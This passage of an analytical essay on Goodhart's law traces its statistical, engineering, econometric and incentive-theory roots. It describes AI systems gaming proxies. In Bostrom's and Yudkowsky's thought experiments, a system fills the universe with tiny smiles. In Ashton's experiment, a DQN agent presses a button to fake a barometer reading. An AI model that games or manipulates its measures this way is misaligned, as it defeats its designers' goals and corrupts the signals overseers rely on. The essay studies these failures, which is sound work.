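The expected goal peaks at about 2.08, when the proxy is near 2.9. Roughly one draw in 1,200 exceeds that proxy value. A case with a proxy value of 3.5 is hardly better than one at 2, and one at 3.9 is far worse than either. But only about one draw in two billion reaches 3.9, so getting such a case takes very strong selection.

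This would be hard to detect in ordinary data. The circle excludes only about three points in a thousand, and the correlation among the rest is still just under 0.8. Someone with a few hundred observations would fit a straight line and expect a goal value of 3.12 at a proxy value of 3.9. At that proxy value, ordinary regression adds 0.78 to the gap between the proxy and the goal, and the circle adds nearly 2.4 more.

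Nothing in this example changes while she selects. The disappointing points near M = 4 were possible from the start, but she would almost never have found one by chance. So when Manheim and Garrabrant write that selection "pushes" the system into a new region, they mean that it picks cases from a region where they are rare.

### Old warnings about extrapolation

Statistics textbooks have warned for generations against extending a fitted line beyond the range of its data. A well-known example is a joke in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (1883). The lower Mississippi had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years, and Twain calculated that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long.

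Economists had also studied regime changes decades before the taxonomy. In 1958 Richard Quandt showed how to estimate a regression in which one line holds up to an unknown point and a different line holds after it. Two years later Gregory Chow published the standard test of whether two sets of observations obey the same regression. Economists call such a change a structural break and usually look for it at a date, such as that of an oil crisis, but the same mathematics applies to a break at a particular wind speed.

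Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift comes even closer to model insufficiency. In covariate shift, people fit a model to inputs from one distribution and use it on inputs from another, while the relation between input and output stays the same. Shimodaira showed that, with plenty of data, the usual fit remains adequate if the model has the right form. If the form is wrong, the best approximation for the old inputs may be a poor one for the new inputs, so he proposed giving more weight to observations that resemble the new ones. The farmer's straight line is an example of this problem. His remedy would help her if she had a few records from wet districts, but it can't help where she has none.

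These results cover both subtypes, but none involves an optimizer. In Twain's joke, the prediction goes out of range as time passes, and in Shimodaira's problem, the shift can have any cause. Garrabrant's possible addition is the claim that the optimization itself causes the shift.

### Engineers who didn't trust their own optimizers

Engineers were dealing with that problem well before 2017. To design a helicopter rotor blade with little vibration, they may have to run a slow simulation for every candidate design, so they build a faster approximation, called a surrogate, and optimize that instead. Booker, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates*, describe the standard practice as building the surrogate, finding the design that minimizes it, and running the real simulation once to see whether that design is an improvement.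 They then ask what the engineer should do if, as often happens, the design is not good enough, a question they call potentially embarrassing.

In the terms used here, the surrogate is the proxy and the slow simulation is the goal. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) studied evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by repeated variation and selection. They found that an algorithm using a surrogate converges to the wrong answer if the surrogate has false optima, meaning peaks that the true function lacks.

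The remedy is older than these papers, and numerical analysts usually trace it to a method that Kenneth Levenberg published in 1944. A simple model of a complicated function is accurate only near the point where it was fitted, so the optimizer may search only within a limited region around that point, called the trust region. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1997) extended the method to the surrogate models engineers use in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*.

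At each step, the optimizer uses the surrogate to find the best design inside the trust region, then runs the true simulation to compare the actual improvement with the predicted one. With the typical settings that Alexandrov and colleagues give, the region shrinks if the actual improvement is less than 10% of the prediction, and may grow if it is more than 75%. For example, if the surrogate predicts a 10-unit cut in vibration and the simulation shows a cut of 0.5, the next step must be shorter. The region does not shrink if the surrogate was too pessimistic, because that error did not lead the optimizer to a poor design. Alexandrov and colleagues describe shrinking the region as "doing less optimization".

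That includes Garrabrant's whole claim about cause, his remedy, and a rule for how much of the remedy to apply. Manheim later advised AI developers not to follow a metric's slope too quickly without external checks, especially in unfamiliar territory. His advice is the trust-region rule without the thresholds.

The engineer, however, can run the true simulation, even if it takes all night, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant assume a decision-maker who can't act on the goal directly and has only the proxy. Without some way to check the proxy against the goal, she can't compute the ratio the engineer uses to decide when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this point to general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful, so developers need a limit based on principle.

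One proposed substitute for checking is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a decision-maker who starts with a distribution of options that she trusts to have an average error of at most c. She ranks the options by the proxy and chooses at random among the top fraction f. Even if all of the error is in that fraction, she overestimates the chosen option by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.01, the average overestimate could be as high as 1 if she chooses from the top 1%, and 10 if she chooses from the top 0.1%. In the circle, a random pick from the top 1% has an expected goal of about 1.95, close to the peak. But someone has to supply the trusted distribution and a value for c. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that lowering f may seem to improve performance until the method suddenly fails.

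### Smiling faces and flooded rooms

Writers on AI risk had their own versions of extremal Goodhart. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI system satisfies the literal criteria of its goal in a way its programmers never intended. In one of his examples, a system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins.

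Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described a narrower class in *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia entry he last edited in March 2016. He argued that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the space of possible solutions. His main example is Bill Hibbard's suggestion to train AI systems on pictures of smiling people so that they would want to make people happy. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system would make each smile as small as possible to fit in the largest number, and would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces that look nothing like the pictures.

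The entry also explains why the failure depends on the strength of the optimizer. A weak system can find only ordinary ways to produce smiles, and these do make people happy, so its builders conclude that it works. Once it can search a wider range of strategies, it finds the extreme ones. Someone at Garrabrant's institute therefore described extremal Goodhart, without using the name, at least 21 months before his post.

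Garrabrant recommends stopping short of the extreme, but Yudkowsky had already argued that this is hard to specify. A system that must put four buckets of water in a cauldron, and gets no credit for more, may still flood the room, because repeated filling by many helpers raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Telling the system to settle for "good enough" doesn't rule this out, because a flooded room is also good enough.

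Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the AI textbook mentioned earlier, had stated the mechanism most compactly. If an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often set the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about. The philosopher Sven Neth quotes the remark in *Against Proxy Optimization* and works through a small example. The true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a utility of 6. At first x can rise without any loss of beauty, and utility climbs to nearly 6.6. After that, every increase in x reduces beauty, and when x reaches its maximum, y is 0 and utility is about 4.25.

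The curve has the same shape as the one in the circle, and in both cases the limit on what is possible causes the failure. But Neth's example has no noise and no sample of past cases. It also shows that an extreme isn't always worse than the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, where utility is 4, maximizing the proxy raises utility slightly.

Garrabrant added statistics to the AI-risk versions of the problem. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote mostly about goals that someone specifies and a machine takes too far. Garrabrant starts from an observed correlation and asks how it can fail at extreme values when it really holds among ordinary cases. That made the problem recognizable to people who work with data, who already had their own names for it.

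### The argument about sugar

Garrabrant's post gives sugar as an example of extremal Goodhart. Humans evolved to like sugar when it was scarce and correlated with good nutrition, and now they get far too much of it. A reader objected in the comments that sugar had been an accurate proxy for calories, and that our ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies. The reader argued that the signal is still accurate, and that the problem is an appetite with no upper limit when the benefit has one.

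Garrabrant replied that this was exactly why the example fitted. Evolution had "learned" that sugar is good from a world with little sugar, and the lesson failed once people became good at getting more.

The reader still wouldn't call extrapolation Goodhart's law. They reserved the term for cases where the signal and the value diverge while at least one of them stays in the familiar range, as when an artificial sweetener supplies the taste without the calories. Garrabrant conceded that not every mismatch between the training data and the world is a Goodhart effect, and relied on his condition that the optimization itself must cause the mismatch.

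Requiring selection pressure rules out some of the paper's own examples. An instrument that misreads a hurricane has met a change in regime, but optimization did not produce the hurricane. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selection pressure would make their boundary-layer example a Goodhart effect, and the same condition has to apply to the instrument.

The reader and Garrabrant agreed on the facts about sugar and disagreed only about the word. Garrabrant's usage is more useful in practice because it groups the failures that someone could prevent by optimizing less. The engineers had grouped the same failures for the same reason.

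### Where noise ends and extrapolation begins

Another reader asked whether extremal Goodhart was "just" a special case of regressional Goodhart. This reader would have classified Lewis's diverging tails, which Garrabrant used as a regressional example, as extremal. Garrabrant replied that extremal Goodhart was not a special case, but that the two can't be completely separated because the regressional effect is always present. He wrote that with the circle, optimization misses the best point and also works against the person who uses it.

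An example from *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a version that Garrabrant posted earlier in 2017 with no causal category, supports him. The proxy is a whole number drawn evenly from 0 to 1,000, and the goal is the remainder after dividing it by 1,000. The goal equals the proxy everywhere except at 1,000, where it is zero. Their correlation is 0.994, and the goal averages 895.5 over the ten highest proxy values. The example has no noise, so the failure can't come from selecting noise. A joint normal distribution, by contrast, has plenty of noise, but its expected goal never starts to fall as the proxy rises.

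Researchers in evolutionary computation had made a similar distinction by 2005. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error from noise, but an approximate model returns the same wrong answer every time, so only evaluating the true function can correct its error.

These cases show that the failures can occur separately, but they don't establish where one type ends and the other begins. Garrabrant connects overfitting to both types. He calls many cases of it extremal, but a model that overfits has often matched the noise in its training data, and he lists the usual safeguard, setting aside data for testing, under the regressional type.

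The reversal is also not a reliable sign of the extremal type. Demski and Garrabrant describe a goal that follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a proxy that is equally likely to be exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. An option with a proxy value of 11 almost certainly has a goal value of 1, because a goal value of 21 is astronomically unlikely. An option with a proxy value of −8 almost certainly has a goal value of 2, so it is better despite its lower proxy value. The error is independent of the goal, and they class the case as regressional. The theorems on tails showed that heavy-tailed noise can also undo the relation between proxy and goal at high proxy values.

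In their 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant consider a metric that depends partly on a factor the decision-maker has ignored. If the factor is distributed like the error she already assumed, they class the result as regressional. They class it as extremal if the factor is distributed differently (model insufficiency) or has a nonlinear effect (a change in regime). The same ignored factor could therefore count as regressional or extremal, depending on the error she had assumed.

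The distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart is real, but it divides states of knowledge more than kinds of failure. Someone who knew the curve of the expected goal at every value of the proxy would choose the option where it is highest, regardless of whether noise or a boundary had shaped it. Demski and Garrabrant come close to saying this. They relate the distinction to the classical one between interpolation and extrapolation, and note that a Bayesian estimate handles both in principle, provided its probabilities can be trusted. They doubt that anyone could trust those probabilities when the options have been optimized to look good by them.

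The distinction matters a great deal to real decision-makers because they know only part of the curve. If the farmer's only problem were noisy rain gauges, she could use her existing records to estimate how much to discount the highest readings. She can't use those records to predict what happens when her fields turn to swamp, because they include no such case.

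## Causal Goodhart and the econometrics of policy

The farmer bought land as she found it. If she had instead poured a bucket of water into a plot's rain gauge, the reading would have gone up but the wheat would have grown no better, which is an example of causal Goodhart. The mistake is easier to make with exam marks or the money supply.

Suppose a student's mark in a mock exam, M, is her ability, X, plus luck, and her mark in the real exam, G, is X plus fresh luck. Ability and the luck in each exam are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A student who earns a 2 in the mock has an expected ability of 1, by Kelley's formula, so her expected mark in the real exam is also 1. If the teacher instead picks a student at random and writes a 2 next to her name, that student's expected ability is still 0, and so is her expected mark in the real exam.

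Both students have a 2 in the register. The first student's drop from 2 to 1 is the regressional effect. The second student drops a further point because her recorded mark no longer depends on her ability.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three subtypes, according to which variable the decision-maker changes.

In a shared cause intervention, the decision-maker changes something that affects both the proxy and the goal. The paper's example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which help students on two correlated tests. In an intermediary intervention, the decision-maker changes a variable through which the goal affects the proxy. For example, a student's knowledge affects her written answers, which determine her mark. A teacher who dictates the answers therefore raises the mark without teaching anything. In metric manipulation,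 the decision-maker changes the proxy directly, as when the teacher writes in a mark of 2.

The table shows what happens if the teacher treats the whole class the same way. Both averages start at 0, and the correlation between proxy and goal starts at 0.5. The exception is the dictation case, where the goal is knowledge, each step adds noise with variance 1, and the correlation starts at 0.58.

| What the teacher does | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation afterwards |
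|---|---|---|---|
| Trains every student to an ability of 2 (shared cause) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dictates answers worth 2 (intermediary) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes in a 2 for everyone (manipulation) | 2 | 0 | Undefined, because marks no longer vary |
| Adds 2 to every mark (manipulation) | 2 | 0 | Unchanged |

The first and last rows fit badly with the idea that a Goodhart effect is a collapse of the statistical relation between proxy and goal. When the teacher trains everyone to the same ability, the correlation disappears, but she has raised the goal as much as the proxy. She has only lost the ability to use the mock exam to pick out strong students. This is restriction of range again, caused by training instead of by an admissions office. When she adds 2 to every mark, the correlation stays as high as before, but the goal has not risen.

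Manheim and Garrabrant concede that a shared cause intervention need not leave anyone worse off. They add that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones. This simple model does not produce that result without a further assumption, such as harm from overtraining, because training everyone to an ability of 3 would give an average real mark of 3.

The distinction between the other two subtypes matters most to an inspector. Re-marking the scripts will catch a teacher who altered the marks, but not one who dictated the answers, because the dictated scripts deserve the marks they got. Manheim and Garrabrant don't draw this conclusion, although it may be the most practical use of their division.

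Manheim and Garrabrant's introductory example doesn't fit neatly into any of the three subtypes. A developer uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant write that such effects can occur without uncertainty or any misunderstanding of the relationships. But a developer who understood how windmills affect the wind would have allowed for it, and later in the same section Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal failures to mistaken or missing causal understanding, or to a lack of foresight.

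### Prediction and planning

Economists had been working on this problem since the 1930s. In a 1938 memorandum, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch argued that statistical relations differ in their autonomy, meaning how well they would hold if other parts of the economy changed. His former student Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure the car's top speed at each position of the accelerator. This relation may be accurate enough to guide the driver, but it can fail as soon as something in the engine changes.

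A year earlier, Haavelmo had shown why the effect of a policy can differ from what a correlation suggests. He considered two variables that influence each other:

y = ax + e₁
x = by + e₂

Pearl (2014) explains in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* that the coefficient a differs from the slope found by regressing y on x. To explain what a means, Haavelmo asked his readers to consider "not a problem of passive predictions, but a problem of government planning". Suppose a, the effect of x on y, and b, the effect of y on x, are both 0.5, and the disturbances e₁ and e₂ are independent with a variance of 1. In past data, y is higher by 0.8 for each extra unit of x. But if a government takes control of x, each unit it adds raises y by only 0.5. If a is 0, so that y influences x but not the reverse, the slope in the data is still 0.4, but the government cannot change y by changing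 x.

If x is the proxy and y is the goal, the last case is causal Goodhart. Unlike Garrabrant's simple model, Haavelmo's equations also cover intermediate cases, in which raising the proxy raises the goal, but by less than the correlation suggests.

Haavelmo also gave a procedure for predicting the effect of a policy. If the government decides to hold income at a chosen level, replace the equation that used to determine income and leave the equations for consumption and investment alone. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this to deleting the equation for the controlled variable. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed the idea into a calculus of interventions in the 1990s. He writes do(M = 2) for setting M to 2, to distinguish it from observing that M is 2. In the exam example:

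E[G | M = 2] = 1, but E[G | do(M = 2)] = 0

The teacher could not discover this difference from past marks alone, however many she had. Suppose ability played no part, and the mock mark affected the real exam by giving students confidence, so that G equalled half of M plus luck with a variance of 1.5. The two sets of marks would have the same joint distribution as before. But if she wrote in a mock mark of 2 and the student believed it, the student's expected mark in the real exam would now be 1. Pearl concludes that a model used to guide policy has to include causal assumptions that statistics can't supply.

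This lesson took a long time to be understood. Pearl recounts a 1992 dispute between the economist Arthur Goldberger, who read ax as the expected value of y if someone fixed x, and the statistician Nanny Wermuth, who replied that the coefficients could not mean that. Each quoted Haavelmo against the other. Economists still argue about Pearl's methods too. In *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, Heckman and Pinto (2013) object that causal diagrams generally can't handle variables that cause each other, which were central to Haavelmo's work. But they agree with Pearl about where the ideas came from, and in *Causality and Econometrics* they trace the economic approach to Frisch and Haavelmo.

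Jacob Marschak asked in 1953 how much causal knowledge a policymaker needs, and found that the answer depends on the policy. In a simplified version of his example, a monopolist can sell q units at a price of 10 − q and has no costs except a tax of t per unit. It makes the most profit by producing (10 − t)/2 units. If the tax has always been 2 and will stay at 2, a forecaster can predict an output of 4 from past output alone. If the tax has varied while demand has not, she can fit a line to past taxes and outputs and use it to predict the effect of another change. But if the tax has never changed and the government now raises it to 4, she can predict that output will fall to 3 only if she knows the demand curve and how the firm chooses its output.

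Garrabrant advises anyone who must intervene to check first that the proxy causes the goal. Marschak goes further by showing which causal knowledge a given decision requires.

### Households that change their minds

Haavelmo's procedure replaces one equation and assumes that the others stay the same. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), attacked the use of this assumption in practice. The large econometric models of the time implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that the features that made these models good at short-term forecasting were unrelated to their usefulness for evaluating policy. Their equations summarized decisions people had made while expecting certain policies, and people would decide differently once they expected different policies.

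His first example was consumption. According to a theory of Milton Friedman's, a household spends a fixed fraction k of its permanent income, which is roughly what it expects to earn in the long run, and largely ignores temporary ups and downs. If permanent and temporary income vary independently, the slope of consumption on income in past data is:

k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary))

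This is Kelley's ratio again, with permanent income in place of the true score. If k is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.45, so an economist would predict that a household spends 45 of an extra 100. If the government sends every household a single payment of 100, and households know it won't be repeated, they will spend almost none of it. If it promises them 100 every year from then on, they will spend 90. The economist's estimate was correct for the old mixture of permanent and temporary changes in income, but it is wrong for both policies.

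Better data would not have helped her. Lucas stressed that his criticism rested on the difference between the economy's true structure before a change of policy and its true structure afterward, not on errors in estimating the earlier structure.

He also explained why successful forecasts had hidden the problem. Forecasters largely ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors ran in one direction. These habits keep short-term forecasts accurate even when the parameters drift, but the drift can make the model useless for predicting a policy's long-run effects.

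Lucas wrote that nearly everything in his essay was already implicit in the work of Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and that the founders of econometrics, including Marschak, had anticipated most of his criticisms.

### Goodhart's throwaway line

Goodhart became an adviser at the Bank of England in 1969. A year later, he and Andrew Crockett published a paper on whether money was a leading indicator of output and prices, and their first results suggested quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). This was encouraging for anyone who wanted to control spending by controlling money. If demand for money depended steadily on incomes and interest rates, the Bank could hope to slow money growth by raising rates.

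In 1971 the Bank of England replaced its ceilings on bank lending with a system called Competition and Credit Control, which encouraged banks to compete. The Bank's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) compared money growth since then with what the old equations predicted. Narrow money, mainly cash and current accounts, had mostly grown as predicted. Broad money, or M3, which includes other bank deposits, had grown persistently faster. The Bank attributed this to changes in the banks' behaviour under the new system. When market interest rates rose, banks could now offer more for large deposits, so higher rates no longer drove depositors away. At times a company could borrow from one bank and deposit the money at another for a profit, which raised M3 without any extra spending.

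Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique. He had noticed that relations between money and incomes had broken down in many countries, and that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank targeted.

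Part of that pattern may have been regressional. Goodhart writes that each country picked the measure whose relation to incomes had looked most stable. Anyone who picks the steadiest of several past relations is partly selecting for luck, so the chosen relation should deteriorate even if nobody reacts to the choice. But luck alone would not usually turn the best relation into the worst, so if Goodhart's observation was accurate, something else also contributed.

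Britain was an odd example of the law when Goodhart proposed it, because the M3 equations had failed before the government publicly committed itself to an M3 target. The government had set limits on domestic credit in 1969 and 1970, but *The long road to 1981* stresses that these were not targets for the money supply. The government published its first M3 target only in 1976. By 1978 a minister told Parliament that a target range for sterling M3 was the best way to quantify the government's monetary objectives (Hansard, 1978).

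Goodhart considers the core of the Lucas critique to be part of his law, because people usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour when a target is meant to control it. But he thinks his law is more general, because authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, and so may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. Lucas's argument doesn't depend on officials having this motive.

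Lucas's claim is more informative than Goodhart's. Lucas's consumption example lets us predict which policy will make households spend less than the old slope implies and which will make them spend more, while Goodhart's wording lets us predict only that a relation will tend to collapse. *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, in the trade publication Central Banking, notes that Goodhart's law appears to pre-date the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law was published first, but Lucas had presented his paper at a conference in 1973.

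### Causal or adversarial?

Garrabrant wrote in a 2017 post that the adversarial type was the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Manheim went further in a comment, saying it was the only one of the four types that Goodhart might have intended.

The British episode gives this reading little support. The banks wanted deposits, and the companies wanted to profit from a gap between two interest rates. Neither had any reason to care whether M3 was high, or to mislead the Bank of England about it. Garrabrant's remedy for the adversarial type, keeping the proxy secret, would probably have made little difference, since the equations failed even though no target had been published.

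The answer depends partly on how one defines "adversarial". Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure adversarial if the collapse is caused by an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The banks meet that condition, but so does a household that saves its tax rebate, and it seems strange to call the household an adversary. In Garrabrant's original model, the agent must also know about the proxy and gain by exploiting it. The household doesn't know that an economist has estimated its consumption function, and would gain nothing by spoiling the estimate.

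The causal subtypes don't fit Lucas's example of the household either. In each subtype, the decision-maker changes one variable, and the other variables keep responding as before. In Lucas's example, the government changes a household's income, and the household then changes its rule for turning income into spending. None of the three diagrams in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper can represent that change of rule.

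In his answer to Lucas, Pearl treats the failure as a badly specified question. This suggests that an economist who wants to know a policy's effect should ask about the whole policy, including its side effects, instead of only the variable the government meant to change. For the rebate, she should ask what happens when each household receives a single payment of 100 and knows it won't be repeated, instead of what happens when income is 100 higher. This repair is sound, but she can't answer the better question without knowing how households form expectations and decide what to spend.

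It seems best to class both the household and the banks of the early 1970s as causal, in a broader sense than the three subtypes allow, and to keep "adversarial" for people who gain from distorting or evading a measure. The banks soon provided an adversarial example too. From December 1973 the Bank of England penalized any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and banks later avoided the penalty by arranging credit for their customers in forms that did not count. Goodhart's official who fudges the figures to claim success is like the teacher who alters marks, a case Manheim and Garrabrant class as causal if the teacher is the regulator. The original law therefore covers more than one of their categories, and Garrabrant's statement describes what the law came to mean more accurately than it describes the events that prompted it.

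Goodhart later formalized the law in terms closer to Garrabrant's. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who fits a prediction model to data that nobody has manipulated and then publishes it. Future applicants can inflate the characteristics that the model uses, at a cost. Suppose one characteristic has a coefficient of 2, and inflating it by *a* costs the applicant 2*a*². Each applicant inflates it by 0.5, which raises the predicted outcome by 1 and costs 0.5. Because everyone inflates by the same amount, the statistician can subtract 1 from every prediction and be as accurate as before. None of the applicants then gains from the manipulation, but they all still bear its cost, because anyone who stopped would look worse than she is.

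If the cost depends on the percentage by which applicants inflate the characteristic, the statistician has to lower the coefficient instead. In both cases, Hennessy and Goodhart follow Lucas's prescription to work out how people will respond to a rule before adopting it. This works equally well for adversaries and for households that merely adapt, so someone who can model the response doesn't need to decide which of the two they are dealing with.

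### A dog with a barometer

Garrabrant gave two reasons why he couldn't find a good AI example: most AI systems did not act in environments where the causal type would be a problem, and those that did could easily avoid it. The first reason is less convincing now than in 2017, because some systems now run programs and edit files. A reader suggested a system whose designers care about humans and have it maximize complexity, because humans are the main source of complexity today. The system could then produce complexity without humans. This example has the right causal structure, but it is a thought experiment.

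Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a working example. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ashton's program controls a dog in Scotland that must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. The dog can't observe air pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time, and the weather in the next period matches the pressure 90% of the time. Going out without a coat gives a reward of 8 in sunshine and −8 in rain. Wearing the coat gives 4 in rain and −8 in sunshine. The dog can also wait for a period or press a button that makes the barometer read high, and each of these actions gives a reward of −1.

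After an honest high reading, the chance of sunshine is 82%, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 on average. If the reading is low, the best plan is to wait for a high one. The wait averages one period over the whole task, so the plan is worth about 4.12. If the dog instead presses the button and goes out without a coat, the chance of sunshine is only 50%, so it earns 0 on average and loses 1 for pressing the button. A dog that does this whenever the first reading is low earns about 2.06.

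Ashton trained two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C found the waiting plan every time and earned an average of 4.15, while DQN learned to press the button every time and earned 2.05. DQN could solve the task when Ashton let it see the pressure, so the barometer misled it. In a second experiment, where pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, A2C again found the best strategy in all ten runs, while DQN still pressed the button.

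Ashton tentatively suggests that DQN can't distinguish genuine high readings from forced ones because it learns from a stored mixture of past experiences, which don't include the dog's previous action. A2C learns only from its current strategy, which may be why it avoided this mistake, though Ashton was surprised that it did.

This is a real but small case of metric manipulation. The program had no record of whether it had just pressed the button, and Ashton acknowledges that this is not the standard way to model a task with hidden pressure. Adding the last action to what the program observes would let it tell the two kinds of reading apart. Ashton supplied the kind of AI example that Garrabrant could not think of, but such a simple fix is consistent with Garrabrant's claim that these errors are easy to avoid. The program had also come to rely on the proxy by itself, whereas most worries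 about proxies in AI concern measures that people have chosen for a system to maximize.

Ashton's other examples are less persuasive. He mentions a program that learned a model of the game *Doom* and found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the game. This looks more like an engineer's surrogate model with a false optimum, which is an extremal failure. He also classifies most known AI failures where a system maximizes the metric but not its programmer's goal as shared cause cases. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's version, a shared cause intervention can raise both the metric and the goal.

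In a later theoretical paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue that a system that learns without accounting for causal structure can end up optimizing a proxy misaligned with the true goal. They add detail to the category by distinguishing three structures, one of which is the familiar case of a confounding factor.

### Less than the Lucas critique

Causal Goodhart is essentially a new name for older ideas. Its main advice, to find out whether the proxy causes the goal before changing the proxy, already follows from "correlation is not causation". That slogan omits the difference between selecting on a proxy and intervening on it. For example, a diner can take a full restaurant as a sign of quality, but the owner can't make the restaurant better just by filling it. But Haavelmo had already made this distinction when he contrasted passive prediction with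 government planning, and Pearl's notation expresses it exactly.

The three subtypes add a little more by highlighting where in a causal chain someone has intervened, although anyone who can draw Pearl's diagrams can work this out.

Causal Goodhart leaves out an important part of the Lucas critique, that people's responses to a policy depend on what they expect from it. A policymaker who used only the three subtypes would check whether income causes spending, find that it does, and send out a rebate. She would have no warning that households respond differently to a payment they know to be temporary.

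The label may still have helped some AI researchers. Ashton pointed out that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, did not explicitly mention causality, and he used Manheim and Garrabrant's category to describe his problem. But his paper also cites 2016 work by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim showing that standard learning methods may fail to find the best policy when there are unobserved confounders. AI researchers had a formal treatment of a closely related problem a year before Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good example.

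## Adversarial Goodhart and the theory of incentives

If a school board pays a teacher according to her pupils' marks, she can make money at the board's expense by altering the register. This is more than a causal mistake, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat it as adversarial because her goals now differ from the board's. Economists had been modelling agents with such conflicting goals for decades before anyone called the problem adversarial Goodhart.

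### Shortlists and cobras

Garrabrant's original post covered adversarial Goodhart briefly. Manheim commented on the post that the dynamics were more complex than Garrabrant had described, and the 2018 paper divides the type into subtypes according to whether the regulator offers an incentive.

The first, adversarial misalignment, involves no incentive. The agent makes his own selection, knowing that the regulator will later select by her metric. In the paper's model, the regulator's metric is her goal plus an error X, and the agent's metric is his own goal multiplied by the same X. Suppose a recruitment agency draws up a shortlist for an employer who will hire the applicant with the highest test score. The score is ability plus a knack for tests, X, and the agency wants its friends to get the job. It lists friends who have the knack and rivals who lack it, because its goal multiplied by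 X is positive in both cases. The shortlist looks balanced, but the top scorer will probably be a friend, without the agency tampering with the test.

If ability, knack and friendship with the agency are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, then friendship and the agency's metric are uncorrelated across all applicants. Among applicants who score 2, the correlation is 0.82. Manheim and Garrabrant let X have any mean, but the correlation across all applicants is zero only if the mean is zero. They name this model after Campbell's law, which is slightly odd because Campbell was concerned with people who corrupt an indicator, which this agency does not do.

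The other two subtypes are "cobra effects", named after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them. In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the metric through a cause, such as breeding, that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects harder on the metric than the regulator would have. For example, a basketball scout who earns a bonus for every inch of his recruits' height may recruit someone as tall as Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record.

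In both, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's old goal. This is close to the starting point of a standard economic model, except that the size of the bonus is fixed at one. Economists leave the size open because they want to solve for it.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" in 1975, the year of Goodhart's paper. He collected cases in which organizations rewarded behavior other than what they wanted. Orphanages existed to place children in good homes, but a director's budget and prestige depended on the number of children living there, so directors made adoption difficult. Universities wanted good teaching but promoted people for research.

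Gibbons (2001) recounts in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that Kerr blamed a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much emphasis on highly visible behaviour. Gibbons adds later cases from Heinz and Sears. Division managers at Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and the mechanics misled customers into authorizing repairs they didn't need.

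Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that modern organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that a reward system that looks foolish may be a sophisticated way to serve both. If they are right, an outsider can't diagnose a Goodhart effect just by comparing the reward with the official goal.

Kerr had examples but no model, and the economic theory of the time could not supply one. In the classic theory, a principal (such as an employer) hires an agent whose effort she can't observe. His output is y = a + ε, where a is effort and ε is luck, and she pays him a salary plus a share b of the output. A larger share makes him work harder but exposes him to more luck, which he dislikes. The best share is

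b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is his aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of luck and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant. If all three are 1, he should get half.

In the classic model, the principal pays for output, which is exactly what she wants, so she rewards the same thing she hopes for. Gibbons admitted to "continuing embarrassment" that the model could not even represent the distinction in Kerr's title, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B."

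### Two tasks and one measure

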